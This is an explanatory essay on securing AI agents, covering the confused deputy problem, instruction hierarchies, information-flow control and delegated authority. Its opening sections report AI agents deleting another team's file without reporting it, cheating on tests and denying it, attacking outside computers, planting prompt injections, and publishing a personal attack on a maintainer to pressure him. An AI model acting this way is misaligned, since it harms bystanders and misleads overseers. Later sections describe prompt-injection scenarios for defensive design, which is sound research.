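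In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one scenario, where no attacker had planted anything, an agent had to free up space in a store of build files that several teams shared. It did so by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and it finished without filing a report.

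OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Gray Swan reports a rate of 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, and Faisal reports 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates. With only 25 scenarios, small differences among the lowest rates probably mean little, but sampling error could not plausibly explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that developers cannot train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking how obvious each boundary was to the agent.

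Harder tasks may bring out more cheating. In July, AISI tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. The argument for also counting small offences is that they predict conduct when more is at stake, as the title *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) suggests. That is plausible but unproven. GPT-6 Astra, a close relative of the model with Gray Swan's best score, had the second-worst cheating rate in AISI's simulated hacking exercises.

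At least one well-known case happened outside a test. Anthropic describes an autonomous agent, built on OpenClaw, that submitted a code change to matplotlib, a Python charting library. When a maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to try to make him reverse the decision.

### Are these just defects?

These incidents can be explained as engineering mistakes. Somebody left a network connection open, somebody else wrote a prompt that made an exercise look impossible, and the software did something undesirable as a result. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, classifies the Anthropic cases as a malfunction caused by misconfigured test environments. Ross McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, calls an earlier breakout by an OpenAI test agent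 more of a containment story than an attacker story, and argues that the security fundamentals of the past three decades still decide the outcome. On this view, engineers should fix the defects, and calling the software an "actor" only adds drama. The press has also used dramatic language, as in the headline on Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, a *Scientific American* report on the AISI incident, which described how agents "went 'rogue' again".

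Much of the objection is correct. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been properly isolated. AISI accepts that its design choices partly enabled what happened. It had not told the agents to stay off the open internet or to leave strangers alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt implied that no permitted solution existed. Anthropic's investigators also anthropomorphised the model, but this made them too lenient. In July they took the model's written statements as evidence of what it believed, which made the attacks look like honest mistakes. They now say they should not have treated the statements that way.

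A misconfiguration can explain how an agent was able to reach a stranger's computer, but not why one model attacked it and another did not. In AISI's exercise, nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs included unsanctioned actions, compared with one of 79 runs by the other models. In some of the Mythos 5 runs that went wrong, the agent had what it needed to solve the exercise as intended. In the 100 simulated exercises, where every model faced the same scenarios, the rates ranged from zero to 60%. A team that records only "network left open" as the cause will close the connection but keep using the same agent.

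A defect is a departure from what the software was supposed to do, so the idea also depends on a specification. A developer can list the permitted steps for conventional payment software, but not for an agent that chooses its own. An agent with ten tools can call them in 10²⁰ different sequences over 20 steps, not counting what it might write in each call. If a developer banned email and calendar descriptions, the agent might still put its message in the title of a shared document. Anthropic concludes that no definition can settle in advance what counts as a failure, because that depends on the setting, what the user meant and what happened afterwards. It asks NIST for a shared vocabulary rather than a bright-line test.

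The strength of this reply depends on the agent's tools. If a payment service accepts only approved bills and registered bank accounts, nobody has to list every route to a fraudulent payment. Specifying permitted effects works well when the effects are few and structured, as with payments, but badly when they are open-ended, as with sending messages, editing documents or running code. Agents are worth having because of these open-ended tools.

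Calling an agent an "actor" does not imply that it has a mind. Lampson's 1971 access matrix gave programs their own rows without attributing intentions to them. The replays support statements of the form "in this situation, this model does this in 60% of runs", which an engineer can use without settling whether the model has intentions. Järviniemi and colleagues call Mythos 5's excuses "motivated reasoning", but this term also describes something they could count. They catalogued 15 types of invalid argument in the models' answers about the maintainer, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. One treated the system's 2026 dates as evidence of simulation, although the year was in fact 2026. The researchers suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, but they lack the training data to show it.

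Treating the agent as an actor also changes what a team tests. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never run a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its scope. Looking for attackers would not have suggested such a test, because devising it requires asking what the agent does when it cannot complete a task by permitted means.

### Threats without an attacker

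The payments team can make its own list of possible harms by going through the agent's row and imagining how each entry might be used by an energetic employee who takes instructions literally and hates to leave a job unfinished.

| What goes wrong | In the payments office | A control outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| **An instruction has two readings** | A clerk asks for "the bills due this week and the ones from Acme", meaning only Acme's bills due this week, and the agent pays both groups | A cap on each day's total |
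| **The permitted route is closed** | The payment service rejects a $12,000 bill because of a $10,000 limit, so the agent pays it in two parts | A limit that applies to the bill and not to each payment |
| **The measure replaces the purpose** | Told to clear the backlog, the agent reports every invoice it cannot match as a duplicate | Spot checks of supposed duplicates |
| **The agent corrupts its own memory** | It saves a wrong guess that a supplier has changed banks, and pays later bills there | A check against bank details that the agent cannot edit |

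STRIDE has no obvious place for the first three rows. The last row overlaps with memory poisoning. Anthropic points out that an agent can save its own mistake to memory by the same path an attacker uses to plant a false entry. An independent record of bank details stops the wrong payment in either case, so the team can add that control without deciding which threat worries it more.

Harm from an uncompromised agent requires a different investigation and repair than a hijacking does. After a hijacking, the team looks for the planted text, removes it and replaces any stolen credentials. If the agent split the payment by itself, there is no planted text to find, and it could do the same thing with new credentials, so the team has to change the limit, the task or the model. Testing differs too, because hired attackers will not discover what the agent does when nobody is attacking it.

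The familiar idea of insider risk covers both threat models. An employee with valid access may take a bribe, fall for a trick or do something foolish, and a sensible company limits the damage without predicting which will happen. TPI notes that the telecoms company Ericsson described agents as "new insiders" in its response to CAISI. The comparison is imperfect because employees differ from one another, whereas a company may run a thousand copies of one model with the same habits. Copies can also build on each other's work. According to AISI, one agent in the July incident left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

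The classification also depends on who is making it. For AISI, the attack on the software project came from its own uncompromised agent, but the project's maintainer faced an ordinary outside attack that used fake accounts. The agent also planted text meant to hijack other people's coding assistants. The maintainer could refuse the malicious code without knowing whether a criminal or a test agent had sent it. AISI accordingly gives outside organisations ordinary security advice, which is to get the basics right and take care when checking code from strangers. It adds that the leaders of the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) have jointly called for action in this area.

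## When a hijacked agent uses its own authority

An email from a supplier tells the invoice agent to send $40,000 to a new bank account, and the agent sends it. The agent is both the victim of this attack and the party that carries it out. In the access matrix, the payment is an attack when the agent is treated as an object (its column), because an outsider has steered it, but an ordinary payment when the agent is treated as a subject (its row), because it holds the right to pay.

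Neither model alone covers this case, because the agent's parts are intact and it had permission to pay. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) uses two graphs. The first records who holds authority and who passed it on. Here it runs from the company and the clerk to the agent. The second records where information came from and where it can go. Here it runs from the supplier through the mailbox and the model to the payment service. The mailbox belongs to both graphs, since the agent has permission to read it and strangers can write to it. The access matrix establishes only that the agent may pay, but a sound decision also has to establish that whatever prompted this payment was entitled to prompt one.

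### The compiler and the billing file

Engineers met this problem decades ago in a compiler, a program that turns the code people write into code a machine can run. The standard account is Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which Hardy calls a nearly true story with inessential details changed. The events took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

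Tymshare kept the compiler in a directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about which language features people used in a file called STAT in the same directory. To let it write to STAT, the company gave the compiler a permission called "home files license", which covered every file in its own directory. SYSX also held the billing file, BILL, so the compiler could write to that too.

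One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file for writing, and the operating system did so because the compiler had home files license. The compiler then overwrote the billing information.

Every permission check passed, and each was correct by the system's own rules. The user had permission to run the compiler and name an output file, and the compiler had permission to write to any file in SYSX. The user named BILL as the output file without having permission to write to it. The system checked only the compiler's permission, because the request to open the file came from the compiler.

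Hardy considers several repairs to the compiler, and none of them works. The compiler could refuse file names outside the user's own directory, but people have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse names in SYSX, but that name didn't exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some users might have legitimate access to files there. It could refuse BILL, but then somebody would have to update the compiler whenever another sensitive file joined the directory. The output code was correct until somebody gave the compiler a new permission, and to discover the problem, a person would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

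Narrower permissions don't solve the problem either. If the license had covered only STAT, the billing information would have been safe, but a user could still have named STAT as the output file and destroyed the statistics. UT Austin's *The Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides, changes the story so that the compiler has to update the billing file as part of its job. The invoice agent is in the same position, since its job is to pay bills and the company can't remove its right to make payments.

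### Ambient authority

Hardy explains that the compiler "serves two masters". Some of its authority comes from the person who runs it and some from its license, and it cannot tell the operating system which to use for a given request. This is ambient authority, meaning permissions that apply to every request a program makes, whoever prompted it. A program that acts for others is a deputy, and it becomes a confused deputy when someone without a permission tricks it into using its own.

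*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines the fault formally. A confused deputy occurs when there is a user *U*, a deputy *D* and a right (*o*, *r*), meaning permission to perform operation *r* on object *o*, such that:

1. *U* does not have the right.
2. *D* has it.
3. *U* sends *D* a request.
4. As a consequence, *D* exercises the right.

The $40,000 payment fits the definition, with the supplier as *U*, the agent as *D* and the email as the request, but so does every correct payment. An honest supplier has no right to operate the payment service either, and sends an invoice to make the agent use it. In Hardy's story, even the harmless recording of statistics meets all four conditions. The definition therefore doesn't distinguish confused deputies from other deputies. It is missing a condition about purpose. Tymshare gave the compiler its license so that it could record statistics, and the compiler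 used it for something else.

A fix has to let a program keep its authorities separate by purpose. Tymshare first added a "switch hats" command that let the compiler specify which authority it was using. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and some of the company's permissions covered things other than files.

### Capabilities

Hardy's preferred solution is the capability. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines capabilities as unforgeable tokens that both designate a resource and confer the right to use it. A file name only designates the resource.

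With capabilities, the compiler starts with a token for the statistics file. A user who wants debugging output hands over a token for the output file instead of typing its name. The compiler writes statistics with its own token and debugging output with the user's. To make it overwrite BILL, the user would need a token for BILL, which the user doesn't have. The compiler doesn't need a list of forbidden names or have to judge the user's intent, because the requester must supply permission to use a file along with its name.

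Hardy was senior architect at Key Logic, whose KeyKOS operating system worked this way, so he had a stake in the idea. The system's builders had feared that capabilities would use up most of the storage, but found that their systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones built on access lists.

### Why the cure only partly carries over

The cure works in a compiler because a programmer decided in advance which token the code that writes statistics would use and which the code that writes debugging output would use. Nothing in the user's source file can change that decision. A language model has no such separate parts. The invoice agent may hold separate capabilities for reading the mailbox, paying and sending email, and at each step the model chooses which to use after reading text that a stranger wrote. The supplier doesn't have to provide a payment capability, because the agent already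 has one.

*Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) similarly distinguishes a single call, where capabilities address the confused deputy, from a program that works through many steps and may hold several unrelated authorities at once. Adding more agents creates more openings for attack. Li and colleagues describe how an attacker can manipulate one agent into instructing a second, more privileged agent to do something that neither the user nor the first agent intended.

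Capabilities still limit the damage. Suppose each time the finance manager approves a bill, the system creates a capability to pay that bill once, in that amount, to the account on file. A hijacked agent could then pay approved bills at a bad time, but it couldn't pay a stranger. This works when somebody can list the permitted actions in advance, as with bills, but not for an open-ended task such as "deal with my inbox".

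David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", unlike the compiler, which engineers could fix. He also passes on a rule from an online discussion between Baibhav Bista and Simon Willison, who named prompt injection in 2022. When a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Under this rule, the invoice agent would lose the right to pay as soon as it opened a supplier's email, because suppliers have no such right. This would prevent the fraud, but it would also block every legitimate payment.

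Zhou and Zhang point out that information can influence a decision without granting authority, and a workable rule has to reflect that distinction. An invoice may show the agent which bill a supplier wants paid, but it must not be able to authorize payment of a bill that nobody approved. Researchers are trying to enforce the distinction either by training the model to follow it or by building a check outside the model that still works when the model fails.

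### Training the model to rank its sources

OpenAI researchers proposed the first approach in 2024, calling it the "instruction hierarchy". In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Willison explains that they trained the model to consider whether a lower-ranked instruction supports or conflicts with the higher-ranked ones, rather than refuse every instruction in untrusted text, since some are harmless. The Decoder gives OpenAI's current ranking as system, developer, user and tool.

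In the payments office, the developer has instructed the agent to pay only approved bills, and the clerk asks it to pay this week's invoices. A supplier's email reaches the agent as tool output, which ranks below both sets of instructions. The agent can follow a request in the email to quote the invoice number with the payment, since this is consistent with the higher-ranked instructions. It should ignore a request to skip the approved list, which conflicts with the developer's instructions.

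This remedy treats the agent as a responsible actor. The company ranks the sources of instructions and relies on the agent to apply the ranking, much as it relies on a clerk to put the manager's orders above a stranger's letter. The remedy needs no changes to the tools, and it can cover tasks that nobody has reduced to fixed rules. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compares the ranking to the "no write up" rule of classical computer security, under which a low-ranked party cannot alter anything above its level. A classical system enforces that rule in code, but a trained model has only a learned tendency to follow it.

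Training can strengthen the tendency. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between instructions from different sources, generating new attacks during training. Average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, which cut the failure rate by almost two thirds. The trained model also reached the ceiling of an internal test of prompt injection against agents. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) calls reliable ranking of instructions a key part of safe deployment.

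But that internal test used fixed attacks, which have repeatedly made weak defences look strong. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes the ranking as brittle in recent evaluations of proprietary models, which can give too much weight to a lower-priority request. A model also has to identify the source of the text it reads, and according to research described in *When Context Gets Root* (2026), it may judge this by the text's form rather than its true origin.

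Even a model that ranks instructions perfectly would not stop a fraudster who sends only false data, such as a forged account number, because that data contains no instruction to rank.

### Tracking where the data came from

The second remedy, information-flow control, treats the agent as untrusted. Software outside the model labels each piece of data by its source and checks the labels before any tool call that matters, so the check can stop an attack even when the model has been completely fooled. CaMeL, a 2025 system from Google and ETH Zurich, was one of the first major designs of this kind for language models. It separates planning from data processing and uses an interpreter to track which values depend on which. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a related system from Microsoft.

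FIDES, from Costa and colleagues, labels data as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from both is untrusted. A second label lists who may read the data. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one document and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read another, only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of both. Two basic policies use these labels. The first allows a tool call with consequences only if the call has a trusted origin. The second allows a call to send information out only if every recipient may read that information.

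If the model read a supplier's email directly, everything it did afterwards would count as untrusted, and it could no longer pay. FIDES avoids this by hiding the email. The invoice agent would work like this:

1. The clerk asks the agent to pay the invoices that arrived today. This request is trusted.
2. The agent fetches the mail. FIDES stores the untrusted text in a variable, and the planning model sees only the variable's name.
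3. The planning model asks a second, "quarantined" model, which has no tools, to find the account number and the amount. The answers go into new variables, also untrusted and also hidden.
4. The planning model calls the payment tool and passes it those variables. Because it has read nothing untrusted, the decision to pay counts as trusted, and the payment goes through.

A planted instruction can no longer make the agent change a password or email the supplier list, because it never reaches the model that chooses the tools. But the account number in step 4 still comes from the email. In the tests by Costa and colleagues, the policy for sending money checks the label on the decision to pay but not the labels on the details, so a forged account number would pass. A stricter policy could require trusted details as well, but then the agent could not pay from an invoice.

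In a better design for the payments office, the agent takes the account and the amount from the approved-bills list, which only the finance manager can edit. For each bill on the list, the agent asks the quarantined model whether a matching invoice has arrived. FIDES can restrict the answer to yes or no, and a policy may accept such an answer even though it is untrusted, because it carries only one bit of information. At worst, a hostile email could then make the company pay an approved bill too early or fail to pay it.

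The question matters as much as the size of the answer. Zhou and Zhang give the example of asking a source whether a draft is approved for release, where a one-word reply decides whether confidential data leaves the organisation. If the invoice agent asked a supplier's email whether the finance manager had approved a new bank account, even a one-bit answer would give the email's sender far too much control.

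### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks and 36 malicious ones across four simulated settings. Against an undefended GPT-4o agent, 152 attacks succeeded, not counting cases that the researchers judged harmless or wrongly scored. Against FIDES with hidden variables but no policy checks, 21 succeeded, and with the checks switched on, none did. An ordinary agent with the same checks but no hidden variables also stopped every attack, but it completed only 37.5% of the banking tasks. The hidden variables let the agent complete some of the tasks that the checks would otherwise block.

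The next table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed when not under attack. The last column gives the share of tasks an agent can plan without seeing any of the data it will handle.

| Setting | GPT-4o, no defence | GPT-4o with FIDES | o1, no defence | o1 with FIDES | Tasks it can plan in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Workspace** | 75.0% | 59.0% | 70.0% | 64.5% | 95.0% |
| **Travel** | 70.0% | 41.0% | 82.0% | 68.0% | 90.0% |
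| **Banking** | 98.8% | 52.5% | 96.2% | 56.2% | 56.2% |
| **Slack** | 93.3% | 47.6% | 87.6% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

In the workspace and travel settings, the stronger model, o1, cut the gap by at least half because it handled the variables more competently. In banking, the gap only narrowed from 46 points to 40. More than 40% of the banking tasks depend on what the agent finds along the way, and many require it to read a file and follow the instructions inside. Prompt injections exploit the same behavior, so the policy blocks these tasks by design. Models newer than GPT-4o and o1, which both date from 2024, should make fewer mistakes with variables, but they still cannot complete tasks that the policy forbids.

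CaMeL's reported drop in task completion is smaller. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks, against 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection covered by CaMeL's threat model succeeded. It also used about 2.8 times as many input tokens. CaMeL ran on a different model, o3, so these figures don't show that it is better than FIDES.

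Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that such comparisons are unfair to the defended agents. Many products make a person confirm every action that matters, so the benchmark credits the undefended agent with work it couldn't do alone. Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, counted the tasks that agents running on o3-mini finished with no human help. An agent that had to ask before every consequential action finished 24.3%. FIDES, which had to ask only when an action failed a policy check, finished 50.1%. Their new system, Prudentia, finished 59.1%, because its planning model is given the policies and can look for a route that complies with them. Flow control therefore saves work for a company that would otherwise confirm every payment by hand, but an agent that would otherwise have run unsupervised still completes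 fewer tasks with it.

Prudentia also lets a user endorse untrusted data. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. But endorsed text counts as trusted, so if the user skims the email and misses a planted instruction, Prudentia no longer protects against it.

### What each remedy guarantees

Training makes attacks succeed less often but does not guarantee that the next one will fail. If the labels and policies are correct, flow control guarantees that untrusted data cannot trigger an action that the policies reserve for trusted sources.

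The labels are the weakest of these conditions. Narisetty and colleagues note that these systems generally trust whatever the user types, so if a clerk pastes a supplier's message into a request, the message is wrongly labelled as trusted. The deployed version of FIDES also treats unlabelled data as trusted. FIDES and Prudentia assume that the tools work as intended, so their guarantees don't cover a lookup tool that has been tampered with. FIDES controls where data goes directly, but an outsider who can see which tools the agent calls may still infer something about the secrets it has read.

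Narisetty and colleagues warn that researchers have tested these systems mostly against fixed sets of attacks. The broken defences of 2025 had looked strong in the same kind of test. In their own test of Progent, which checks each tool call against written rules, the average success rate of ordinary attacks fell from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written to get around Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. These results are encouraging, but they come from one small model and one handmade adaptive attack.

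Labels also don't record who holds a right or whether the task behind it still exists. *DelegateGuard* (2026) describes a helper agent that keeps a working token after the user cancels the task. The paper combines labels with capabilities tied to a purpose, and uses a monitor outside the model to check every operation that moves data.

Neither remedy deals with an agent's own mistakes. Kolluri and colleagues exclude hallucinations and misread tasks from their guarantee. If the agent misreads the clerk's request about Acme's bills and pays too many, every label involved may still be "trusted".

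A company can use both remedies, and for some tasks it will need both. Suppose the finance manager is travelling and emails the clerk a list of urgent payments, with a supplier's message quoted underneath. The clerk endorses the email so that the agent can act on it. The flow check now treats the whole email as trusted, including the supplier's message. If that message contains a planted instruction to pay somebody else, only the model's training can keep the agent from following it.

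## Whose identity and authority the agent uses

When the invoice agent sends a payment request, the payment service has to identify whose request it is. This determines which row of the access matrix applies, and so how much a hijacked or careless agent can spend. The agent can log in as the clerk, share an account with other software, or have its own identity and receive some of the clerk's rights.

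| Arrangement | What the payment service sees | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent impersonates the clerk** | The clerk | The service cannot limit, block or log the agent separately |
| **The agent runs on a shared service account** | An account name such as "finance-automation" | Anyone who can instruct the agent gets the account's rights, and nobody can tell who asked |
| **The agent has its own identity and delegated rights** | The invoice agent, acting for the clerk | Setup takes more work, and the service has to check both names |

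### Logging in as the clerk

An agent can impersonate the clerk without getting all of the clerk's access. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues' *RFC 8693*, an internet standard for exchanging access tokens, allows impersonation limited in scope or time. For example, a token might let the agent act as the clerk at one service for one minute. That would prevent excessive access, but the token would still not show the payment service that an agent was involved.

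According to NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on identity for agents, sharing passwords with agents has quickly become common, and many people also run agents on their own computers under their own accounts. NIST considers this particularly harmful for payments and health information, where nobody should be able to deny a transaction afterwards.

Impersonation can also hide an agent's limitations. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical physician's agent that logs in to a telemedicine portal with the physician's credentials. The portal gives it access to a patient's whole record, including a video assessment by a specialist. The agent can read only text, so it suggests a diagnosis without the video. If the agent had identified itself as text-only, the portal could have sent the recording to a person for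 review.

### Sharing a service account

A service account is a login for software instead of a person. Developers often give an agent access to one with an API key, a long password that the agent sends with each request. NIST points out that these keys do not prove who is using them, usually give broad access, and often end up unprotected in configuration files and logs.

A shared account also lets users do things through the agent that they could not do directly. Suppose a trainee may pay bills of up to $500, but the shared account has a limit of $50,000 because some clerks need that much. If the trainee asks the agent to pay a $40,000 bill, the payment service checks the shared account's limit and pays. This is the confused deputy again, with an employee in place of the outsider. Nobody has to plant instructions, and the trainee may not even realise that the bill was over their $500 limit.

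The same thing can happen with information. A trainee who cannot open the payroll files might ask the agent what the company spends on each department's salaries. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which set out a possible NIST project on agents, asks how a company can tell whether a user may see what an agent has put together from several sources, but leaves the question open. Checking the trainee's right to each file would not be enough, because the agent could still infer salaries from permitted documents, as in Anthropic's example.

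### "Speaks for", quoting and "for"

The third arrangement needs a way to describe a request that comes from two parties at once. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) provides one. It splits access control into two questions, "Who said this?" and "Who is trusted to access this?". The answer to the first can be complicated on a network, because a request may reach a file through several machines that deserve different amounts of trust. The file's guard may therefore need to distinguish "Abadi working through a remote machine" from simply "Abadi".

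The theory is about security principals and the statements they make. A principal can be a person, machine, program or encryption key. Let *C* be the clerk, *G* the invoice agent, and *s* a statement such as "pay bill 318".

The simplest relation is "speaks for":

*G* ⇒ *C*

If the agent says *s*, the payment service may proceed as though the clerk had said *s*. This suits the clerk's own encryption key, whose only purpose is to carry the clerk's statements, but for an agent it amounts to impersonation. The "speaks for" relation covers every statement the agent makes, although the theory also allows weaker versions, such as "speaks for the clerk when asking to read".

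Quoting is much weaker:

*G*|*C* says *s*, which means *G* says (*C* says *s*)

The agent reports that the clerk said *s*, but the clerk may not have said it, because the agent "could be mistaken or lying".

Delegation gets its own operator, with the acting party first:

*G* for *C*

In words, this is the agent acting on the clerk's behalf, with the clerk's permission. Lampson and colleagues treat it as a new security principal, distinct from both the agent and the clerk. Two statements set it up:

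1. *C* says (*G*|*C* ⇒ *G* for *C*)
2. *G*|*C* says (*G*|*C* ⇒ *G* for *C*)

In the first statement, the clerk tells the payment service to treat the agent's quotations of the clerk as requests from "the agent for the clerk". In the second, the agent accepts. An axiom, *C* ∧ *G*|*C* ⇒ *G* for *C*, lets the service act on a statement that the clerk and the agent have both made. From then on, the agent can make a request as "*G* for *C*" by quoting the clerk. Both have to consent because a request from "the agent for the clerk" is supposed to involve both.

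The quotation makes the agent state in each request whom it is acting for, which Hardy's compiler had no way to do. An agent that works for four clerks therefore cannot use one clerk's rights on another's task by accident.

The payment service can now keep separate entries for the clerk, the agent, and the agent acting for the clerk. The theory doesn't specify what the third entry should allow.

### The same idea in a token

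Most agents that use delegation today rely on OAuth, the standard that lets someone connect a calendar app to an airline account without giving the app the airline password. The user approves the connection, and an authorization server issues the app an access token that works only for certain purposes.

OAuth's designers had conventional apps in mind. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for agents, finds that unmodified OAuth pushes developers towards either replaying the user's token, which is impersonation, or using broad static keys. In token exchange, an alternative specified by Jones and colleagues, the agent sends the authorization server one token representing the clerk and another representing itself, and the server issues a new token that names both. If the agent sends only the clerk's token, the exchange allows only impersonation.

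A token for the invoice agent might contain this:

```
{
  "aud": "https://payments.example.com",
  "exp": 1796472000,
  "scope": "pay-approved-bills",
  "sub": "clerk@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent@example.com" }
}
```

The "sub" field (short for "subject") names the clerk, the represented party. The "act" field names the agent as the actor. The other fields limit the token to one service, set its expiry time (noon on 5 December 2026, in seconds since the start of 1970) and state its purpose. If the server left out "act", the token would identify only the clerk to the payment service.

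This is close to "*G* for *C*", but the consent works differently. In the 1992 theory, the clerk and the agent each make a statement. In token exchange, the authorization server vouches for both of them and decides whether to name the agent. The clerk's token can include a field, "may_act", that names who may act for the clerk. This field is roughly the clerk's half of the agreement, and the token the agent presents for itself is roughly the other half.

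A token with the right names can still allow too much. An agent that requests several scopes at several services in one token is requesting every scope at every service. Suppose the invoice agent requests "read" and "write" at the mailbox, the approved-bills list and the payment service. It needs three rights, to read the first two and write to the third, but it has requested six. One of the extra three would let it write to the approved-bills list, and so approve the bills it pays. Separate tokens for each service would avoid this.

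Scopes are also short labels, so they can't easily express a permission like "this bill, up to $1,200". NIST notes that this weakness led to a newer extension, Rich Authorization Requests, which can specify permissions in more detail.

### The intersection rule

A sensible entry for "the agent for the clerk" allows only what three separate limits all allow:

effective authority = the agent's ceiling ∩ the represented party's rights ∩ the task grant

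The symbol ∩ means the overlap between sets, here sets of permitted actions. The agent's ceiling is the most that the company lets this agent do for anyone. The represented party's rights are what the clerk could do without the agent. The task grant is the part of those rights that the clerk has given the agent for this job.

Suppose the company lets the invoice agent make payments of up to $5,000 and the clerk make payments of up to $50,000, and the clerk has asked the agent to pay a printer's bill of up to $1,200. When the permissions differ only in their limits, they overlap up to the smallest limit, so the agent may pay up to $1,200. The next table adds two variations and compares them with a shared account that has a $50,000 limit.

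| | Agent's ceiling | Represented party's rights | Task grant | Limit under the rule | Limit with the shared account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The clerk delegates the bill** | $5,000 | $50,000 | $1,200 | $1,200 | $50,000 |
| **The trainee delegates the bill** | $5,000 | $500 | $1,200 | $500 | $50,000 |
| **The clerk mistypes the grant** | $5,000 | $50,000 | $12,000 | $5,000 | $50,000 |

A different limit matters in each row. The task grant keeps the agent to its job, the represented party's rights stop the trainee from gaining authority by going through the agent, and the ceiling limits the cost of a typing error. The $40,000 payment to a fraudster would fail in all three cases, but it would go through if the agent used the shared account or the clerk's login.

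The payment service needs both names to apply the rule. It cannot apply the agent's ceiling if the request names only the clerk, or the trainee's $500 limit if the request names only a shared account. A token with "sub" and "act" fields supplies both names. However, RFC 8693 leaves the policy to each company and does not require computing an intersection, so a company could adopt token exchange and still let the agent do everything the clerk can.

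A limit on each payment does not limit the total. An agent that may pay $1,200 at a time could pay it 20 times and spend $24,000, so the grant should cap the total and name the payee. Even a cap on the total can fail when two requests arrive together. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the payment-controls company ChainIT, describes how both requests can be checked against the same remaining balance and go through. It proposes setting the money aside before authorizing the payment, so that a second request cannot draw on it.

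Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, propose a similar rule that a company could add to its existing permissions. In their design, an agent may open a folder only if a user who may open it has delegated to the agent, the folder is within what that user delegated, and the agent is working in a project that the folder belongs to. The agent loses access when the delegation expires or its session leaves the project. This rule differs from the previous one in using the project in place of the agent's ceiling. Ibrahim and Li, who work at Huawei, support the design with formal proofs and with speed tests on synthetic permission data, but these don't show how hard it would be for a real company to maintain.

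Strict intersection can also block access that a company wants to allow. Lampson and colleagues mention a user who delegates to a database system, which then combines its own authority with the user's to reach the files that hold the data. Payroll software is similarly designed to let employees see their own payslips even though they cannot open the payroll file themselves. This is safe if the software's code determines which payslip each person sees. Giving an AI agent the whole file and instructing it to show people only their own payslips would not be safe, because a clever question might get it to show others. The company can instead give each employee the right to view their own payslip, keep the file access inside ordinary code, and let the agent use the employee's right, so that the intersection rule works normally.

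### Chains of agents

An agent may pass part of its job to another agent, and the same rule applies at each step. The second agent's authority is the overlap of the first agent's effective authority, the second agent's own ceiling, and whatever the first agent hands over. Suppose the invoice agent, which may pay up to $1,200, asks a foreign-payments agent with a ceiling of $20,000 to pay $300 abroad. The second agent may pay up to $300. If the invoice agent tried to hand over $3,000, the limit would be $1,200, because an agent cannot pass on authority it doesn't have.

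Authority can therefore only shrink or stay the same along a delegation chain. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a widely used login standard, requires this and recommends time limits. It also lets companies cap chain length. Ibrahim and Li express such a cap as a number *K*. At *K* = 0 an agent cannot delegate at all, and at *K* = 1 it can delegate once, to an agent that cannot delegate further.

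The arithmetic holds only if each agent acts under the authority passed to it. If the foreign-payments agent uses its own $20,000 limit whenever another agent asks, it becomes a confused deputy, and the limits set earlier in the chain have no effect.

A token can record a chain of actors by placing one "act" field inside another. The outermost field names the current actor, and the innermost names the first. But Jones and colleagues specify that the earlier names are for information only and services must not use them in access decisions. A payment service would violate the standard if it refused a request because an untrusted agent was in the middle of the chain. The authorization server has to narrow the rights each time it issues a new token, because the payment service does not check the earlier steps.

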